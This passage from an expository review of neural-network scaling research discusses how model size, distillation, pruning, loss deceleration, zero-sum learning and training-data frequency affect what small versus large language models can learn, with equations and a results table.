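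The large teacher network still did the part of the search that took the most compute. It was 500 times as wide as the student, so its first 10.2 million steps took as much compute as about 5 billion steps of training the student. A fair test of whether the student could find the solution alone would involve training it for those 5 billion steps.

### Speed, information and room

In language experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, small models trained directly caught up with distilled ones when given enough training. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, with enough training, such models also caught up with several of the pruned ones. So when text is plentiful and the measure is average loss, a small network often finds a comparable solution by itself, but more slowly. Parity is different in practice because each additional working switch multiplies the examples needed by roughly the total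 number of switches, which makes the search effectively impossible.

Size can also limit what a network holds, even when the search goes well. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised task made up of $P$ separate features, some much stronger than others. Gradient descent finds each feature suddenly, the strong ones first, and a student network needs only about $P\log P$ neurons to find them all, so the search needs only a little spare width. But a student with fewer than $P$ neurons learns roughly as many features as it has neurons, and more training doesn't remove the remaining loss.

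The same kind of limit applies to storing facts. A person's name doesn't imply their birth date, so there is no compact rule for a network to learn. A small network therefore cannot store all the facts that a much larger one can, whatever teacher or starting weights are used.

The argument from compression is strongest for skills that follow a compact rule but earn little reward until most of the rule is learned. Some multi-step reasoning is probably like this, which would help explain why the 32-billion-parameter model learned so much from R1's solutions. Those solutions also contained information that correct answers alone don't provide, so search doesn't account for all of the gain. The evidence is less clear for smaller students. R1's 7-billion-parameter student stayed well behind R1 on AIME, but this doesn't prove it was too small to do better, since longer or better distillation might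 have closed some of the gap.

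## How model size changes the course of training

Researchers can also study the benefit of size by finding out when during training a large model starts to outperform a small one. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They point to data pruning, distillation and model pruning as signs that size may help indirectly, through its effect on training. If so, developers might produce that effect without adding parameters.

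### Where the loss curve bends

Mircea and colleagues trained six models, with 14 to 472 million parameters, for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens each. On logarithmic scales, each loss curve is close to two straight lines. The loss falls steeply for several thousand steps and then, quite abruptly, much more slowly. They call this loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

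$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d},$$

where $L_d$ and $t_d$ are the loss and the step at which the two lines meet, and $r_d$ is the later rate of improvement. With a rate of 0.013, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9%. With a rate of 0.035, it lowers the loss by 2.4%.

| Model | Loss at the slowdown | Step of the slowdown | Later rate | Final loss, formula | Final loss, measured |
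|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.86 | 3.88 |
| 37 million | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 285 million | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
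| OLMo, 7 billion | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

The last two rows show larger models, included as a check, from OLMo, a family of openly published models. Another team trained them with larger batches and, judging from the formula, for more than twice as many steps, so their losses aren't strictly comparable with those in the other rows.

These figures imply that most of the benefit of size comes before the slowdown. Between the smallest and largest of the six models, the final loss in the formula falls by 1.09, from 3.86 to 2.77. If the smallest model had the largest one's loss at the slowdown but kept its own slow progress afterwards, it would finish at about 3.01. The lower loss at the slowdown therefore accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.09 drop, and faster progress afterwards for about 0.24. Changing the later progress first gives contributions of 0.78 and 0.31 instead. On a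 logarithmic scale, where the order doesn't matter, the split is three quarters to one quarter.

Later progress matters more in longer runs, because a faster rate of improvement keeps widening the lead. Between the two OLMo models, later progress accounts for about half of the gain. It also matters more when the learning rate declines during training, as it does in most real runs. When Mircea and colleagues repeated their experiments with a declining learning rate, the share of the gain due to later progress rose from a quarter to about 35%.

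After the slowdown, the loss fell by 0.19 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest, or by 0.25 and 0.56 with a declining learning rate. The usual scaling law doesn't predict this difference. Its data penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so the same extra text should lower the loss equally at every model size.

The small models may have had less left to learn. By the end, the smallest had trained on about 9,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the compute-optimal 20. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when models of different sizes each get a compute-optimal amount of training, their loss curves coincide after being rescaled to end at the same point. So a larger model follows much the same course as a smaller one when training length grows with size.

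### Improvements that cancel out

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which a change to the weights improves the predictions of some tokens and worsens those of others. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$ over some interval of training, they measure the cancellation as

$$D = 1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i\left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

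Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.6, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.4. The changes average 0.5 in absolute value, but the average loss falls by only 0.05, so $D$ is 0.9.

Overall progress equals the average size of the changes multiplied by $1-D$, the share of the changes that survives cancellation. Around the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself would cut progress by a factor of 1.5. Over the same period, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the surviving share fell from 50% to 5%, which cut progress tenfold.

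The cancellation starts in the gradients, the directions in which each token's loss changes fastest. As training approaches the slowdown, the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose each other. The cancellation seems unlikely to come from updates so large that they overshoot the best weights for some tokens. Mircea and colleagues found that the loss surface became flatter after the slowdown, and that the gradients alone predicted the change in each token's loss almost perfectly.

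These measurements describe the slowdown better than they explain it. When a network reaches the lowest average loss possible for its size, the gradients of all tokens must cancel completely, whether the network lacks capacity or the text is unpredictable. This would happen even with a perfect predictor. After "She poured the coffee into the", every "cup" in the text pushes the probability of "cup" up and every "mug" pushes it down. A high value of $D$ means that a model has few ways left to improve on some tokens without getting worse on others, but it doesn't show whether another set of weights of the same size would do better.

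### How more parameters reduce the conflict

Extra parameters can let training reduce the loss on tokens that would otherwise conflict. Suppose raising a certain weight lowers the loss on one token and raises it on another by the same amount. If the model has only that weight, no change to it lowers both losses. Adding a second weight that affects both losses in the same direction, even weakly, allows both to fall.

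The measurements fit this explanation. After the slowdown, changes in loss cancelled less in larger models. Their gradients cancelled more on average across all parameters, but larger models had more parameters with relatively little cancellation, and training could make progress through those. Mircea and colleagues suggest this is why larger models improve faster after the slowdown, though they didn't test it by changing the amount of conflict directly.

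### Looking for the benefit without the size

The larger part of the benefit, the lower loss at the slowdown, is hard to separate from model size. Most of it was present by step 32, when the largest model's loss was about 1.4 lower than the smallest's. At step 8,192 it was still about 0.96 lower. The drop in loss from one step is roughly the size of the weight update, multiplied by the size of the gradient and by how well the two line up. Larger models improved faster at the start mainly because their gradients were larger, which Mircea and colleagues consider a simple consequence of having more parameters. They do not say how a developer could produce the same effect without adding parameters.

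However, a fast start can't be the whole explanation. The largest model reached a loss of 3.16 by the slowdown. According to its own fitted curve, the 14-million-parameter model would need about 200 million times as many steps to reach that loss as it took to reach its slowdown. A delay of even a few thousand steps would not produce such a gap, so small size must keep limiting the model's progress.

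The study offers no method that reproduces the benefit of size. It comes closest with a comparison of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, on a 144-million-parameter model. AdEMAMix, which keeps a longer memory of past gradients than the standard AdamW, raised the later rate from 0.043 to 0.050 and lowered the loss at the slowdown from 3.21 to 3.15. It also seemed to reduce the cancellation. But the increase in the later rate is no larger than the fit's reported uncertainty, and Mircea and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Training with Muon reached the slowdown in 1,569 steps instead of 5,650, then became unstable, possibly because the learning rate never declined. Changing the batch size or the length of the training passages had no visible effect on the cancellation.

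### Making a rare skill common

*Why Larger Models Learn More*, a later study by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), shows that more frequent training examples of a skill can substitute for model size, though only for that skill. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of an artificial task. In one task, the model had to work out a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the task from much rarer examples, and they could also answer comparisons that they hadn't seen in training.

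Small models seem to learn a little from each rare example and then forget it. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which training on ordinary text moved the weights with the direction needed for the task. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the two directions were almost at right angles (average cosine similarity below 0.0001). In a 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from step to step, so ordinary text often disturbed the weights used for the task.

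The models also learned the task less well when the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in larger, less frequent groups. A limit on what the network can hold would not depend on how the examples were spaced, so this is good evidence that forgetting during training plays a part.

Their mathematical explanation, though, is about capacity. A network of width $N$ has to share $N$ features among several tasks. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has the utility

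$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that comes from the task and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's importance within it. The lowest average loss comes from keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task supplies 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features in each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A network with room for three features learns only features of the common task. The rare task's main feature has a utility (data share times importance) of 0.05, which ranks fifth, so the network would need room for five features to learn it. If the developer raises the rare task's share to 20%, its main feature enters the top three and displaces the common task's third feature.

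Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model, although they didn't compare the compute required. The example shows the limit of this approach, since the small network has enough capacity for the rare task but not for both that task and everything that lowers the average loss more. Mohri and colleagues' low-rank argument about junk text uses the same reasoning. Parity is the opposite case because it is easy to represent but hard to learn.

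### Theories based on training and on capacity

Scaling laws alone can't settle which limit matters, because a power law can come from slow training or from limited capacity. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a simple model that includes both. As in Zhang and Du's analysis of data selection, the function to be learned is a sum of many patterns, and the strength of pattern $k$ falls as $k^{-b}$. By time $t$ the network has learned about the first $t^{1/b}$ of them. But a network of size $N$ works with only $N$ random mixtures of the patterns, so it can't learn many more than $N$. If the contribution of pattern $k$ to the target falls as $k^{-a}$, then for all but very easy tasks the loss is roughly

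$$L(t,N)\approx L_0+c_t\,t^{-(a-1)/b}+c_N\,N^{-(a-1)},$$

where $L_0$ is the irreducible loss and $c_t$ and $c_N$ are constants. With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, the values in one of their simulations, the exponents are 0.4 for time and 0.5 for size. The best use of ten times the compute is then about 3.6 times as many steps and 2.8 times the size.

In this model, larger networks learn faster and can reach a lower loss. Training a network for longer doesn't remove the part of the loss caused by its limited size. Averaging several small networks doesn't remove it either, because averaging only evens out the effects of their random starting weights. Kim and colleagues' ensembles did beat larger single models, but the training text was so scarce that memorization was the main problem.

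The random mixtures stay fixed during training, whereas a real network adapts its features to the task. When Bordelon and colleagues trained ordinary image networks, the loss fell faster with compute than the fixed-feature model predicted. Their follow-up, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), finds that learned features don't change the exponents on easy tasks, so any improvement in the exponent is limited to hard ones.

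Ren and colleagues allow the features to change, in a network with one hidden layer. The network learns them in sudden steps, which are spread over time and shrink in size, so together they add up to a smooth power law. If the strength of feature $p$ falls as $p^{-0.8}$, the loss falls with training time as $t^{-0.75}$ until it approaches a floor, which is proportional to $m^{-0.6}$ for a network with $m$ neurons, ignoring logarithms. The features are at right angles to each other, and a learned feature drops out of the gradient, so learning one hardly interferes with learning the next. The theory therefore leaves out most of the conflict that Mircea and colleagues measured.

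Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, leave out training altogether. Their model predicts the next word from the current one. Each of the $d$ words in the vocabulary has $N$ fixed random numbers to represent it, and instead of training step by step, they calculate the best possible fit. With plenty of text, a word with frequency $p_i$ effectively receives the fraction $p_i/(p_i+\nu)$ of one dimension, where $\nu$ is chosen so that

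$$N=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{p_i+\nu}.$$

The model predicts well after words much more common than $\nu$ and poorly after much rarer ones.

Natural language has many rare words. The most common word is roughly twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. With these frequencies and a very large vocabulary of $d$ words, a width of $d^{\beta}$ removes only about the fraction $\beta$ of the error that an unlimited width would remove. For 50,000 words, a width of 224 would remove half of that error, and removing three quarters would take a width of about 3,300. More text wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the best fit.

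The predictions closely match fits to two real text collections, but the model uses only one word of context, and its word representations are random. A network that learns its representations might use the same width better. Enoch and Dohmatob also describe an earlier result by Kunstner and Bach, who placed no limit on width and found a power law in training time instead, because gradient descent is slow to learn what follows rare words. Uneven word frequencies can therefore produce a power law in either width or training time.

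### What the theories predict for pruned and distilled models

In all three theories, a small network has a floor that depends on its size. A teacher or inherited weights could help the network approach the floor sooner but not get below it. Busbridge and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since ordinary training on fresh text eventually caught up with distillation. Xu and colleagues' pruned models fit it less well, because their lead over models trained from scratch stopped shrinking between 250 and 500 billion tokens. If that lead persisted no matter how long both kinds of model trained, it would suggest that training from scratch gets stuck at a worse solution, a possibility that none of the three theories includes.

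Distillation may remove one source of zero-sum learning. A teacher's probabilities cover both "cup" and "mug" as continuations of the same context, which removes the conflict between them, but not the conflict between different contexts that need the same weights. A distilled student should therefore show less cancellation than an ordinary model of its size, but probably more than its teacher. Mircea and colleagues measured only ordinary models, so this prediction is untested.

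The theories of limited capacity predict that a pruned model will lose rare patterns in its training text before common ones. The early loss of factual recall in Jin and colleagues' pruned models is consistent with this, because many facts appear only a few times. Retraining on the same mixture of text wouldn't restore all the lost facts, since a smaller network performs best on average by using its remaining capacity for common patterns.

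Distillation on worked solutions changes the training mixture. When DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on R1's solutions, long reasoning went from a small part of the training text to a large part. In Huang and colleagues' account, that change alone could free capacity for reasoning at the expense of other skills. If so, a small student that went back to training on ordinary web text should gradually lose much of its reasoning ability. If reasoning instead needs as little capacity as parity, the student should keep most of that ability.
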